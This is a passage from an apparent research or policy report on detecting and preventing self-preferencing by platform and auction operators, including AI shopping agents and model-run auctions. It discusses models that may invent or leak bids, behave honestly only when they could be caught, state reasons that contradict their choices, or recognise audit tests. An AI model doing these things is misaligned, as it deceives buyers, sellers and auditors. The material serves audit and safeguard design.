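If the affiliate won a larger share of auctions when the model knew about the ownership, the model would be self-preferencing without being told to. The final condition would show whether an instruction could stop it. Researchers would also need to vary which model wrote the bids, or they might mistake a preference for familiar prose for favoritism toward the company. They would need about 435 auctions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 6.7 percentage points.

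In a harder version, the model would hold the sealed bids in a second-price auction and tell the winner what to pay, while another copy of the model bid for the affiliate. The researchers would record every bid and message, so they could count how often the model running the auction invented a bid or disclosed a rival's. They could then compare markets where bidders can and cannot check the price, to see whether the model is honest only when someone could catch it.

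## How a biased operator can be detected

Researchers who build their own auction can record every bid and message in it. In a real market the operator keeps those records, so what an investigator can prove depends on their access. Anyone can record the rankings, a bidder also knows its own bids and what it paid, and an insider can rerun the operator's decisions. *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* notes that no test for self-preferencing is firmly established, and two reasonable tests can give opposite results for the same market.

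### Comparing rankings from outside

The least demanding test uses only what a shopper can see. Researchers record each product's position, price, rating and delivery time, and check whether the operator's products rank higher than others with the same features. Several of the studies of Amazon's brands worked this way. The test, like those studies, can wrongly suggest bias because outsiders cannot see some differences in quality. For example, a fair ranking may put Amazon's batteries higher because customers return them less often, but researchers cannot see the return rates.

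Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, start from what a fair ranking would be. They call a ranking unbiased if no other order could make buyers better off without making sellers worse off, or the reverse. In their model, the operator sorts products by a score:

score = a × log(price) + b × appeal + favouritism

Appeal is how much buyers would want the product regardless of its position, and the last term applies only to products the operator favours. An operator that cared only about buyers would set a to zero, while one that wanted to maximise sales revenue would set a and b equal. Either would be unbiased if the last term were zero.

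Researchers cannot directly observe a product's appeal to buyers. The feature-based test estimates it from data such as ratings and reviews, while an outcome test infers it from sales. If the operator ranks fairly, products in the same position at the same price should sell about equally well. Suppose that in third place, at the same price, outside sellers' batteries sell 100 packs a day and Amazon's sell 60. Amazon's batteries have then reached third place with less appeal than outside sellers' batteries needed. Quality that researchers cannot observe does not mislead them in this test, because it affects sales.

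Reimers and Waldfogel compared the tests on simulated markets in which they had set the true bias. The outcome test gave the right answer in 98% of cases and the feature test in 78%. When the simulated operator was fair, the feature test was right only 13% of the time, mostly because the simulations often gave the operator's products a different hidden quality from the rest.

The tests also gave conflicting results on real data. On Amazon's daily page of about 50 discounted e-books, Amazon's own titles ranked about 5 places higher than their features justified. The outcome test put the advantage at 43 places, because Amazon's titles sold half as many copies as others in the same position. On Spotify's lists of new music, songs from the major record labels, which own stakes in Spotify, ranked 1.2 places higher than their features justified. But the outcome test suggests that Spotify ranked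 them too low, because they were streamed 44% more than other songs at the same rank. Reimers and Waldfogel present these results as illustrations, and their e-book sales figures are estimates that may be less accurate for Amazon's titles.

The outcome test is the better of the two where sales data exist, but an operator can defeat it. The test assumes that a given position helps all products equally. If Amazon gave its batteries a badge that raised their sales in every position, the batteries would appear to deserve a high rank. The test also needs adapting for AI agents, because when an agent fills the cart, sales reflect the agent's choices and any product it favours will look popular. Returns and repeat purchases would be better evidence of what customers wanted.

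### Swapping the owner

An experiment can rule out hidden differences in quality. As in the auction test proposed for language models, the tester submits pairs of offers that differ only in who owns the seller, and randomizes the ownership and the order. If the operator chooses the affiliate clearly more than half the time, the ownership label must be the cause, because nothing else differs systematically.

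Small preferences take many trials to detect. Suppose the operator really chooses the affiliate 55% of the time. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this, and accepts a 5% risk of accusing a fair operator. The number of paired trials is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The 0.5 measures how much a single result varies if the operator is fair, and the square root measures how much it varies if the operator is biased. The 0.05 is the difference the tester wants to detect. Over 780 trials, a fair operator would choose the affiliate about 390 times, and the count would seldom fall outside 363 to 417 by chance. The biased operator would choose the affiliate 429 times on average. A 60% preference would take about 190 trials to detect, and a 52% preference about 4,900.

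The calculation assumes that trials are independent. If the tester runs each pair of offers ten times and the answers for the same pair have a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises to nearly 1,500 trials. Testing one pair of headphones 780 times would reveal little about the rest of the market.

Two studies of AI shopping agents show how to run such experiments, although neither tested ownership. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Three models each chose a product from every page.

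Because the changes were random, Allouah and colleagues could estimate each one's effect separately. For a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time, a "Sponsored" tag lowered that to between 8% and 9%, depending on the model. An "Overall Pick" tag raised it to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. Newer models have replaced all three, but an auditor could use the same design and add a tag that names the operator as the seller.

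How often an agent chooses a product may not show how strongly it prefers that product. An agent that always picks the affiliate's headphones when prices are equal might switch to save $1, or might still choose them at twice the price. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure the strength of a preference by raising the price of the favoured product until the model chooses it only half the time. They used six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, each matched on price, rating and specifications. One product in each pair carried a sales message, such as a claim to be the best-selling model. They tested eight price gaps from 0% to 26%, and balanced which product carried the message and which came first.

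Over 113,472 trials with seven models, Buecheler and colleagues found large differences that did not show up in choice rates. When GPT-4o was choosing headphones, it picked the product at least 95% of the time under six of the conditions, but those conditions were worth from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. An auditor could measure an ownership label the same way. If the label were worth 5%, the agent would be as likely to choose the affiliate's headphones at $105 as identical ones at $100. These figures also depend on how sensitive the model is to price in general, so they are a poor basis for ranking different companies' agents.

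Both experiments randomised positions to control for order effects. In the main tests by Buecheler and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the first option 56.3% of the time. That is larger than the 55% preference in the sample-size example, so an auditor who always listed the affiliate first could mistake an order effect for favouritism.

Familiar brand names can also mislead an auditor. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), language models chose among ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models picked the real brand. If Amazon's agent chose Amazon Basics over an unknown brand, the familiar name alone might explain the choice. The auditor could use only invented brands and randomly choose which to label as the operator's, or give the same offers to another company's agent and check whether it has the same preference.

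Outsiders can't easily run a clean ownership test in a live shop, because they cannot list a product as Amazon's own. A seller could list the same item with and without Amazon's delivery service, but the two offers would differ in delivery as well as in what Amazon earns. Testers could submit invented offers to the model behind a shopping agent through its developer interface (API), but the model may behave differently there than in the shop.

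Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through the consumer websites and the APIs, a fraction of a second apart. On average, the website and the API shared only 12% of their cited web domains for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. Answers also changed between repeats on the same website. A test that finds no bias through the API may therefore miss bias on the website that customers use.

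An operator could also recognise the test. Pairs of identical offers from unknown brands are unusual, and software that detected them could treat them fairly while favouring the affiliate elsewhere. Testers can make the test harder to recognise by using realistic offers and spreading them among ordinary requests.

### Traces in bid records

Auctions leave more evidence than rankings because investigators can compare each bid with the others. An affiliate with last look has no reason to pay much more than the best outside bid, so its winning bids should cluster just above that bid. In the two-bidder model of last look, with values between $0 and $1, such an affiliate could win by less than a cent every time, while an honest affiliate would do so in about 4% of its wins.

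In an auction where the lowest bid wins, a bidder who receives leaked bids should bid last, close to the deadline, and win by a small margin. Ivanov and Nesterov (2019), in *Stealed-bid Auctions*, looked for this pattern in more than 600,000 Russian procurement auctions. They trained a program to tell winners from runners-up using only such clues. In fair auctions, the program would do no better than guessing, provided that the timing of bids had nothing to do with their prices.

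Timing and price can be related for innocent reasons. A careful bidder may study the job for longer and then offer a lower price. Honest bidders who fear a leak may also wait until the last moment, especially those with low costs, who have the most to lose. Ivanov and Nesterov corrected for this by deleting the winner from each auction and treating the runner-up as the winner. Any link between timing and winning that remained presumably had an innocent cause, so they subtracted it. They estimated that leaks affected about 9% of auctions, less than the 16% that Fischer and colleagues attribute to them, and raised prices by 1.5% overall.

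Narrow wins can have innocent causes. Two bidders may rely on the same public estimate of an item's value, or an affiliate's software may have learned from past auctions what rivals usually bid. But a bidder that is merely good at guessing should lose by a cent about as often as it wins by a cent. An affiliate that often wins narrowly and almost never loses narrowly probably knows the other bids.

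An operator that owns both the item and the affiliate can hide this pattern at no cost. The affiliate can bid a random amount above the outside bid, because the extra money stays within the company. Hiding the pattern costs more when someone else owns the item, as on Google's exchange, where the publisher would have received most of the extra money.

Phantom bids leave a different trace, with prices clustering just below the winner's bid. Advertising buyers can look for this pattern in their own records. In *Questioning Second-Price Auctions in Ad Tech*, Wilson (2018) checked what the advertising company AdRoll paid on four exchanges that described their auctions as second-price. On one exchange, AdRoll regularly won for a small fraction of its bid, as a buyer would expect. On another, it usually paid exactly what it had bid. On a third, it often paid either its full bid or about 90% of it,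 which is odd because a rival's bid is supposed to set the price.

Strong competition can also push the price close to the winning bid. If bidders' values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the second-highest bid will be within 5% of the highest in 5% of two-bidder auctions and 62% of twenty-bidder auctions. An investigator therefore needs to know how many bidders took part. A reserve price can also bring the price close to the winning bid, since a seller would ideally set it between the top two bids. Such a reserve is legitimate if the seller chose it before seeing the bids. Wilson adds that AdRoll might have misunderstood some exchanges' rules, or that header bidding might explain part of the pattern.

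A buyer can get stronger evidence by changing its bids at random. Suppose it bids $10 in a random half of similar auctions and $12 in the other half. Under second-price rules with a fixed reserve, the higher bid wins some extra auctions at prices between $10 and $12, but the number of wins at less than $9.50 should be about the same in both halves. If the $12 half has far fewer of these cheap wins, the buyer's own bid is raising the price.

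It is hard to tell whether an exchange uses bids to set future reserve prices. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018) finds that many of the obvious ways to test this are flawed. Varying bids at random across all auctions, for example, gives inconclusive results unless the variation follows the groups for which the seller sets separate reserves. *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, by Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues, adds that a seller's other business rules can make the effect harder for a buyer to detect.

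Operators can also avoid attention by cheating in only some auctions. MediaPost's *Who's On First, What's Going On With Second* reports that OpenX, an advertising exchange, found rivals charging first-price amounts in supposedly second-price auctions, mainly for the most expensive advertising space. An average over all auctions could hide this, so investigators should examine auctions for expensive space separately.

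If the $9.99 bid against an outsider's $10 is a real bid from an affiliate, investigators would have to show that the affiliate's bids followed sealed outside bids more closely than public information could explain. This test would not catch an affiliate that bids its full value without seeing any other bids, which breaks no rule.

### Replaying decisions from inside

An investigator with access to an operator's systems can rerun logged auctions or searches, removing or swapping the labels that identify the affiliate, and count how often the winner changes. A fixed scoring formula always gives the same result for the same inputs, so if the affiliate loses when only its label changes, that is close to proof that the label decided the outcome.

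Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a changed winner proves little by itself. The direction of the changes can reveal a bias even when their number barely rises. Suppose an investigator reruns 1,000 decisions without altering anything and 80 come out differently. After the labels are swapped, 90 come out differently, which looks like almost no effect. But 65 of those 90 changes favour the offer that now carries the affiliate's label, and 25 go the other way. Random changes would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 attempts.

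The investigator also needs the same version of the model. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top. A replay on the current model might therefore miss bias in the earlier model or find bias that it didn't have. The exact wording of the prompt matters too, because *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) shows that models' stated preferences depend on how they are asked. A faithful replay would need the prompt, the model's settings, its memory of the customer and the pages it had read.

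Removing the label may not hide a product's owner. A model can recognise Amazon Basics by name, and it may favour descriptions written by its own family of models because the style is familiar. Conventional ranking systems can infer ownership too. *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (Haupt, 2026) lists delivery method, return policy and seller ratings as features that may reveal whether the platform is the seller. A replay that left such clues in place could show no effect even though the system favoured the affiliate.

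Haupt proposes letting ownership affect a ranking only through a sound prediction of what customers will do. If people are more likely to buy an item because Amazon sells it, Amazon may rank it higher, but only by as much as that prediction justifies. The operator would measure how strongly each feature is associated with ownership and publish a cutoff. Features above the cutoff could help predict purchases but could not enter the ranking formula directly.

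Past sales are a poor basis for these predictions, because products the operator favoured will have sold more. Haupt therefore proposes that the operator randomise the ranking for a small slice of traffic, such as 0.01%. A shop with 10 million searches a day would show results in random order for 1,000 of them and learn how products sell in positions it did not choose for them. The operator would also log each candidate offer, its owner, the predictions at the time and what the customer did. Haupt extends the test to AI agents, which can favour an affiliate earlier, when they decide which shops to consider. The agent's logs would have to include offers it never opened.

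Haupt's standard can miss the effects of past favouritism. A brand that people recognise because the operator favoured it for years may sell better even in a random position, so the operator could keep ranking it higher and still pass. The operator also calculates the predictions, so an auditor would have to check that it had not inflated them for its own products.

An investigator with inside access can also read the code, the prompts and the rewards used in training. An instruction to promote the company's products is direct evidence, as the "Allow Negative" setting was at FTX. Rewards need closer attention because they can create a preference that appears nowhere in the code. Suppose a company trains its agent to maximise profit per conversation, and earns $15 when it sells its own kettle and $7.50 when an outsider sells one. The agent gets twice the reward for selling the company's kettle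 and may learn to recommend it more, although nobody told it to. An operator could hide an instruction by adding it after the inspection, which is a reason to compare the inspected system with logs of live decisions.

Asking the model why it chose an offer is much less useful. GPT-4.1-Mini's stated preference among news sources was the opposite of the one its choices revealed, and many of the travel assistants that promoted sponsored flights did not disclose the sponsorship. If a model gives ownership as a reason for its choice, investigators have a lead, but they learn little from an answer that mentions only price and quality.

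### Who can run these tests

Rivals and sellers have the strongest motive to look for bias, but they usually have only their own data. They can record rankings, vary their bids and pool their records with others. When Google announced its move to first-price auctions, it said it would report all bids to publishers, including those from its own buying tools, and would tell buyers the price needed to win. That makes some of the tests on bids easier, although Google supplies the figures. A company that sues can obtain more data. For example, the limits on AdX's variable fee are known from Google's litigation files.

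Researchers can collect public results and run experiments on models they have access to. In the European Union, some may also request internal data under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law that covers the largest online platforms and search engines. At the end of August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to the search engines that the DSA regulates most strictly. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that this subjects ChatGPT to independent audits and data requests from researchers, and requires OpenAI to address risks to online shoppers.

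Researchers may not be able to use the DSA to investigate self-preferencing. The law gives approved researchers data for studying "systemic risk", but Reimers and Waldfogel doubted in 2024 that self-preferencing counted as one. A study of harm to shoppers might be more likely to qualify than a study of unfairness to sellers, even if both needed the same ranking and sales data.

Independent auditors can examine the operator's systems more closely, but a general audit of risks does not have to include a replay with the owners swapped. An auditor who depends on the operator for future work would also have a conflict of interest. A court can appoint its own observer instead, and Google's US advertising business will have a monitor.

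Regulators are best placed to combine the methods, because they can demand internal records that other investigators cannot see. The SEC had the time of each order as well as each trade, which let it show that Pipeline's customers got worse prices from its affiliate. To investigate an AI operator, a regulator would also need the version of the model that made the decision, which it cannot obtain if the company has deleted it.

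## Technical designs that stop an operator from favouring its own side

If an operator deletes its records before an investigation begins, investigators may be able to prove very little. Some designs would prevent favouritism from the start by removing the information or discretion it depends on. Each design limits a different power, and some have been tested far more than others.

| Design | Power it limits | Status |
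|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids with deposits | Inventing or changing bids after seeing the real ones | Mathematical proofs for certain markets |
| Secure multiparty computation | Reading private bids | Used in a Danish farm auction in 2008 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Misreporting the winner or the price | Researchers have built and timed some parts |
| Trusted hardware | Reading bids or changing the auction program | Available, but depends on who runs the machine |
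| Proposer-builder separation | Copying other people's trades | In use on Ethereum since 2022 |
| Separate AI instances | Passing private information to an affiliate | Proposal |
| Fixed rule, with a model preparing the inputs | Choosing winners freely | Formulas are common, but untested as a safeguard here |
| Blinded offers | Recognising the affiliate | Partly tested, by hiding names |
| Outside model as judge | Judging one's own affiliate | Proposal, though researchers have measured judges' biases |

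### Sealed envelopes with a deposit

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope left on a public table. A bidder uses a formula to turn the bid and a long random number into a code, then hands over the code. Nobody can read the bid from the code, and the bidder cannot later pretend that the code stood for a different bid. When the bidder reveals the bid and the random number, anyone can check that they produce the same code.

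The envelope must also resist tampering by people who cannot open it. With some schemes, an auctioneer could turn the code for a $10 bid into a valid code for $9 without knowing either amount. Once the bidder opened the original, the auctioneer could open the altered version. Auctions need one of the existing schemes that prevent this.

Envelopes alone do not stop phantom bids, as Ferreira and Weinberg (2020) show in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*. Suppose the only real buyer is equally likely to value an item at $1 or $2, and the reserve price is $1. An honest auctioneer earns $1, but a dishonest one can add a fake envelope containing $2. If the buyer bid $2, the auctioneer opens the fake, and the buyer wins the tie and pays $2. If the buyer bid $1, the auctioneer leaves the fake sealed and collects $1. Average revenue across the two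 cases is therefore $1.50.

The auction cannot simply stop when an envelope stays sealed, because an honest bidder might lose their connection and a vandal could block every sale. Ferreira and Weinberg's solution, the deferred revelation auction, makes silence expensive:

1. Each bidder submits a sealed bid and puts down a deposit.
2. The auctioneer forwards all the sealed bids to every bidder and closes the bidding.
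3. The bidders open their bids, and the auctioneer forwards these too.
4. The highest opened bid wins and pays the second-highest opened bid or the reserve price, whichever is higher.
5. Bidders who opened their bids get their deposits back. The winner receives the deposits of those who did not.

With a deposit of $1, the auctioneer no longer gains from the fake envelope. If the buyer bids $1, the auctioneer can leave the fake sealed, collecting $1 but losing the $1 deposit, or open it and sell nothing. It earns nothing either way, so its average revenue falls back to $1.

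An auctioneer can still submit a fake bid that it always intends to open, but it has to choose the amount before seeing any real bids. The fake bid then works like a higher reserve price. If the reserve is already the most profitable one, raising it loses money on average.

Sealing the bids also removes an affiliate's last look, but the affiliate can still bid above its own value without seeing the other bids. In the earlier example with values between 0 and 1, an affiliate with a value of w could seal a bid of (1 + w)/2 and open it as the rules require. The company's combined profit would still average 0.583 instead of 0.5. Ferreira and Weinberg's proof does not rule this out, because it assumes the auctioneer values only revenue, not the item.

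### How large a deposit, and in which markets

The deposit can be modest if very high values are rare enough. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a deposit equal to the optimal reserve price is enough for any number of bidders if the chance of a high value falls at least as fast as in an exponential distribution. For values spread evenly between $0 and $1, that deposit is 50 cents.

In some markets no deposit works. Suppose the chance that a buyer would pay at least x dollars is 1/x, for any x above 1. An honest auctioneer earns $1 on average from one such buyer. A dishonest one can seal ten fake bids, each far higher than the last, and open only those below the real bid. It earns at least $9.80 on average after forfeits, because it can set the fake bids so high that it seldom forfeits anything. This distribution is extreme (its average is infinite), but the example shows that the deposit has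 to suit the market.

An auctioneer that controls the messages can also cheat by telling bidders different closing times. It could tell Alice at 10:00 that bidding has closed, ask her to reveal her bid, and use what it learns to seal a fake bid. It could then send the fake to Bob at 10:20 and tell him at 11:00 that bidding has just closed, and neither bidder would see anything wrong.

Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2023), in *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*, stop an auctioneer from favouring itself by having everyone post messages where all the others see them at once. The auctioneer can add messages but cannot delete, delay or alter anyone else's. A public blockchain or a room full of bidders could serve as this channel. Chitra and colleagues prove that the auction works for many markets where very high values are relatively common, but not for the most extreme ones.

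The deposit in their proof can be far larger than the reserve price. If doubling the price cuts the share of willing buyers to a quarter, each bidder must deposit eight times the reserve price multiplied by the number of bidders, which comes to $8,000 with ten bidders and a reserve of $100. An affiliate could borrow that from its parent company more easily than a small outsider could raise it, so this safeguard against favouritism might keep outsiders away.

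*Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (Ganesh and Zhang, 2025) extends the design to some sales of several items. For example, it works when a seller has five identical items and each bidder wants one, even though the auctioneer could claim to have six and let a fake bidder win the extra one. The general condition is that the possible sets of winners form a mathematical structure called a matroid.

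Ganesh and Zhang prove that the auction is not credible in any market that breaks the matroid condition. Suppose a landlord is letting two neighbouring shops, one bidder wants both, and two others want one each. This market breaks the condition because serving the first bidder rules out both of the others. Ganesh and Zhang also prove that, for the exponential-type markets, no deposit smaller than Ferreira and Weinberg's is enough.

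For markets that share capacity in more complicated ways, Lovén and colleagues use an ascending auction in which bidders publicly announce when they drop out. The auction requires a fixed list of bidders that the operator does not control. In their simulations, the checks caught every kind of tampering they tried, but missed a phantom bidder when they removed the list. Even with the list, their proof does not cover an operator that secretly controls one of the listed bidders.

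### Computing with bids that nobody can read

In the deferred revelation auction, everyone eventually sees the bids, and an operator could use them in later sales. Secure multiparty computation keeps the bids hidden by splitting the auctioneer's job among several computers, none of which can read a bid by itself.

Danish sugar-beet farmers used this method in January 2008. They held contracts to deliver beets to Danisco, Denmark's only beet processor, and wanted to trade these contracts with one another after the EU cut its support for sugar-beet production. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues explain in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* that Danisco was a poor choice of auctioneer because the bids would reveal each farmer's productivity, which Danisco could use when renegotiating their contracts. But Danisco would not accept an auction run without its involvement, since it administered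 the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts. Hiring a consultancy to run the auction would have been expensive.

Danisco, the growers' association and a research project therefore ran one server each. Suppose a farmer wants to buy 100 tons of production rights. The farmer's computer picks a random number, say 37, and sends the servers 137, 174 and 211, which are 100 plus one, two and three times 37. Another farmer wants 50 tons and picks −20, so the servers receive 30, 10 and −10. Each server adds its two numbers, giving 167, 184 and 201. These go up in steps of 17, so going back one step from 167 gives the total, 150 tons, without anyone having seen either farmer's figure. (The real system uses a kind of arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing.)

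The servers had to find which of 4,000 possible prices matched supply with demand. They started at the middle price and checked whether total demand exceeded total supply, using a procedure that revealed neither total. Each comparison ruled out half the remaining prices, so about 12 were enough.

The auction had 1,229 bidders, whose bids contained about nine million numbers. According to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, the computation took about thirty minutes, and around 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. That is fast enough for an occasional farm auction but not for online advertising, where an exchange has about a tenth of a second. Computers have improved since 2008, but the number of comparisons in an ordinary first- or second-price auction also grows with the number of bidders.

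The Danish system depended on the three organisations behaving honestly. Any two could have combined their shares and read every bid, and the system did not check whether a server had followed the procedure. *Publicly Auditable MPC-as-a-Service* (2021) describes servers that publish proofs anyone can check. These proofs guard against false results, but they do not stop servers from secretly pooling their data.

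An operator can also defeat the method by running most of the servers under different names, so the servers need known, independent owners. Even then, the operator's affiliate can overbid without reading anyone else's bid.

In *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions*, Chung, Wu and Shi (2025) study platforms that may collude with buyers or sellers. They find that a platform can earn almost nothing if the auction must make honesty the best strategy both for individual buyers and for a platform colluding with a single buyer. A platform colluding with one buyer closely resembles an operator with an affiliate, so better cryptography may not be enough if the operator expects to make a profit. Where protection is possible, their methods require less work than general-purpose ones. Doubling the number of buyers only slightly more than doubles the work, whereas with general-purpose methods it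 at least quadruples it.

### Proving the result without revealing the bids

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A proof counts as zero-knowledge under the formal test in *State of the Art Report* (2023) if whoever checks it could have produced a convincing imitation of the whole exchange alone, and so learns no secret from it.

In a second-price auction, the operator could publish the sealed bids, the winner, the price, say $6, and a proof that this was the second-highest of those bids. The losing bidders' names and any lower bids would stay secret. The operator could not prove a price of $9.99 unless somebody had already submitted a sealed bid of $9.99. However, the operator might still read all the bids, and the proof would still be valid if one of them came from a fake bidder.

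Simple proofs of this kind are now quick. Alpos, Heimbach and colleagues built two for *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026). One ties a bid to a particular auction, and takes 13 milliseconds to make and less than one millisecond to check. The other shows that a bidder has paid a deposit without revealing which bidder, and takes 47 to 159 milliseconds to make. Neither shows that the right bidder won at the right price, which would take a larger proof.

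Trusted hardware is a simpler option. A special chip runs the auction program in a protected area and signs a statement of which program it ran. The chip works on readable bids, so it avoids most of the extra computation needed to work on hidden ones. But Bogetoft and colleagues point out that somebody still has to install, update and back up the machine. If the operator does this, outsiders must trust both the chip's maker and the operator, which has a motive to interfere. Bogetoft and colleagues would rather give each server in a multiparty computation its own secure chip, so that breaking into one machine does not expose all the bids.

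### Splitting the job on Ethereum

A blockchain is a good public noticeboard only if nobody controls what goes up on it. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, a block producer, called a proposer, adds a new block about every 12 seconds and can see many transactions beforehand. A proposer that also trades is both an operator and a participant in the market.

Proposer-builder separation divides this job between a proposer and specialist builders, who arrange transactions into blocks and bid to have theirs used. A go-between called a relay shows the proposer each bid but hides the block's contents until the proposer has accepted the bid. If a builder has found a trade worth $50 and bids $45, the proposer can take the $45 but cannot copy the trade.

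Proposers have used software called MEV-Boost for this since 2022. It lets small proposers share in the profits from ordering transactions without becoming expert traders. But builders now have the conflict of interest, because they may also trade for themselves. A builder with its own trading desk or exclusive access to customers' orders can often afford to bid more, so it wins more blocks. Winning more blocks makes customers more willing to send it their orders. By late 2024, two builders, Beaverbuild and Titan, were producing most of Ethereum's blocks.

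In 2025, Ethereum's developers chose a version of proposer-builder separation built into the blockchain's own rules for an upgrade planned for 2026. This design would reduce the need to trust relays but would not stop builders from trading for themselves. In June 2026, Alpos and colleagues still described a single proposer for each block who could read pending bids, exclude rivals and bid after seeing their offers.

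Alpos and colleagues propose giving parts of the proposer's power to two committees. Bidders send sealed bids anonymously to the first committee, which certifies that the bids arrived on time. After the deadline, the bidders reveal their bids to the second committee, which makes sure that all the certified bids count. The first committee needs an honest majority, while the second needs only one honest member. The design also hides which current auction each bid is for, because a bidder who knew they had no rivals could offer almost nothing. Alpos and colleagues have built the two proofs, but the full system remains a proposal.

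Lovén and colleagues propose instead that buyers pay the owners of the goods directly and that the operator receive a fixed fee for each unit delivered. A percentage commission, like the one Google's exchange charged, would bring back the motive to raise prices. The proof also requires that the operator have no tie to any bidder, so the design works only if the operator gives up its dual role.

### Separating AI agents

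The same ideas could apply when a language model runs the market. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction platform for AI agents, modelled on online advertising, with separate parts for users, agents, data and the auction itself. Google's advertising tools show why such a division is not enough, because its ad server, exchange and buying tools were separate products with the same owner. In the paper's example, three groups of agents compete to plan a business trip, and the exchange would have a stake in who wins because its fee would be $215, $336 or $365 depending on the group.

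A company that kept both roles could run one instance (a separately running copy) of its model as the operator and another as the participant. This would need at least four barriers:

- **Memory:** the participant's instance cannot read rivals' bids, and the operator's cannot read the affiliate's costs or plans.
- **Credentials:** each instance has its own passwords and permissions, and the affiliate submits offers through the same channel as outsiders.
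- **Objectives:** the company does not reward the operator's instance for the affiliate's sales or for the group's profit.
- **Logs:** each instance keeps its own records, which the other cannot read or edit, and neither set goes into training the other role's model.

These barriers would block the kind of access that let ITG's secret trading desk see customers' orders, but they would not remove preferences that both copies learned in the same training. The judges that Awuni and colleagues tested favoured their own model families even though the models exchanged no messages.

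Before submitting a proposal, the affiliate could also run 500 versions through its own copy of the judge model and send the one that wins most often. An outsider without access to that model would have to guess which version would do best. The operator could give all bidders equal access to a test copy, but they would then compete partly on how well their proposals score with the judge rather than on how well they serve the buyer.

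### Limiting what the model decides

The operator can also use a published formula to choose the winner. The model extracts the price, delivery date and length of guarantee from each written offer, and ordinary software calculates the score. Anyone with the offers can check those inputs and repeat the calculation. The operator could use a zero-knowledge proof to keep some of the inputs private.

A fixed formula still leaves the model discretion if one of the inputs is a grade the model assigns rather than a fact. Suppose the formula values each point of quality on a ten-point scale at $10, and an outsider asks $55 and the affiliate $62 for equally good work. If the model gives the affiliate 8 and the outsider 7, the affiliate wins by the equivalent of $3, even though the formula was applied correctly.

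Blinding the offers would make it harder for the model to recognise the affiliate. The operator would remove names, put every offer into the same format and shuffle the order. Removing names is not enough by itself, since the models that judged medical answers still favoured their own when the names were hidden. A standard format could also hide a familiar writing style, but the software that rewrites the offers might describe some better than others. An offer's content can also identify the affiliate, for instance if only one company can deliver within two hours. A dishonest affiliate could agree on a signal in advance, such as a price ending in 37 cents.

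Shuffling the offers gives each bidder an equal chance of benefiting from a model's preference for the first offer it reads. This prevents systematic favouritism, but the preference remains, so luck can still decide close contests.

The operator could instead have another company's model judge the offers. The operator would no longer control the judge directly, but it would still control the instructions and offers the judge receives. It could also try several judges and keep the one that favours its affiliate. To prevent that, an independent party could choose the judge at random after the bidders have sealed their offers. The judge's developer would also need to have no stake in the outcome, which may be hard to arrange if the operator is one of its large customers.

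Using several outside judges helps only if their biases differ. Suppose each of three judges picks the affiliate 55% of the time when two offers are equally good. If their errors are otherwise independent, a majority vote picks the affiliate 57.5% of the time, so the panel is more biased than any of its members. AI judges could share a bias in practice, since Khan and colleagues found that models with strong preferences among news sources tended to agree with one another.

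### A rule can be unfair even if everyone follows it

Cryptography can show that an operator applied its rule, but not that the rule is fair. An operator could choose scoring weights that favour its affiliate, as in the AI-Work example, and still supply a valid proof for every result. Publishing the rule would at least let outsiders argue about it, although a US court rejected a proposal to open Google's auction code.

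A model's judgement is harder to check than a price. Anyone who has the bids from a second-price auction can work out the price and get the same answer. If a model decides that one holiday suits a family better than another, the operator could in principle prove which model it used, what instructions it gave, and that the model produced that answer. This proof would not show that the family got the better holiday, and an honest rerun might choose the other one. Restricting the model to facts that anyone can check would make favouritism easier to spot, but many customers use an AI agent because they want its judgement.

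## Rules on ownership, conduct and loyalty

Proof that an operator followed its own rule does little to help a seller whom the rule disadvantages. That seller needs a law or a court order, and the four main kinds differ in which part of the conflict they remove.

In the earlier example of steering, an operator made $25 by selling a buyer its own product, $10 more than the $15 commission it would have earned on an outsider's product. Suppose the product is a pair of headphones.

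Structural separation requires the company to sell one of the two businesses. If it sells the headphone business, it earns $15 whichever pair the buyer picks, and the $10 motive disappears. A smaller motive may remain, because an outside seller that pays a $20 commission is worth $5 more to the operator than one that pays $15.

Functional separation lets the company keep both businesses but gives each its own staff, data, systems and incentives. The people who rank headphones are judged only on commissions, so they gain nothing by promoting the company's own pair. But the shareholders still gain $10 on every sale steered to that pair, and the directors who set up the separation can weaken it.

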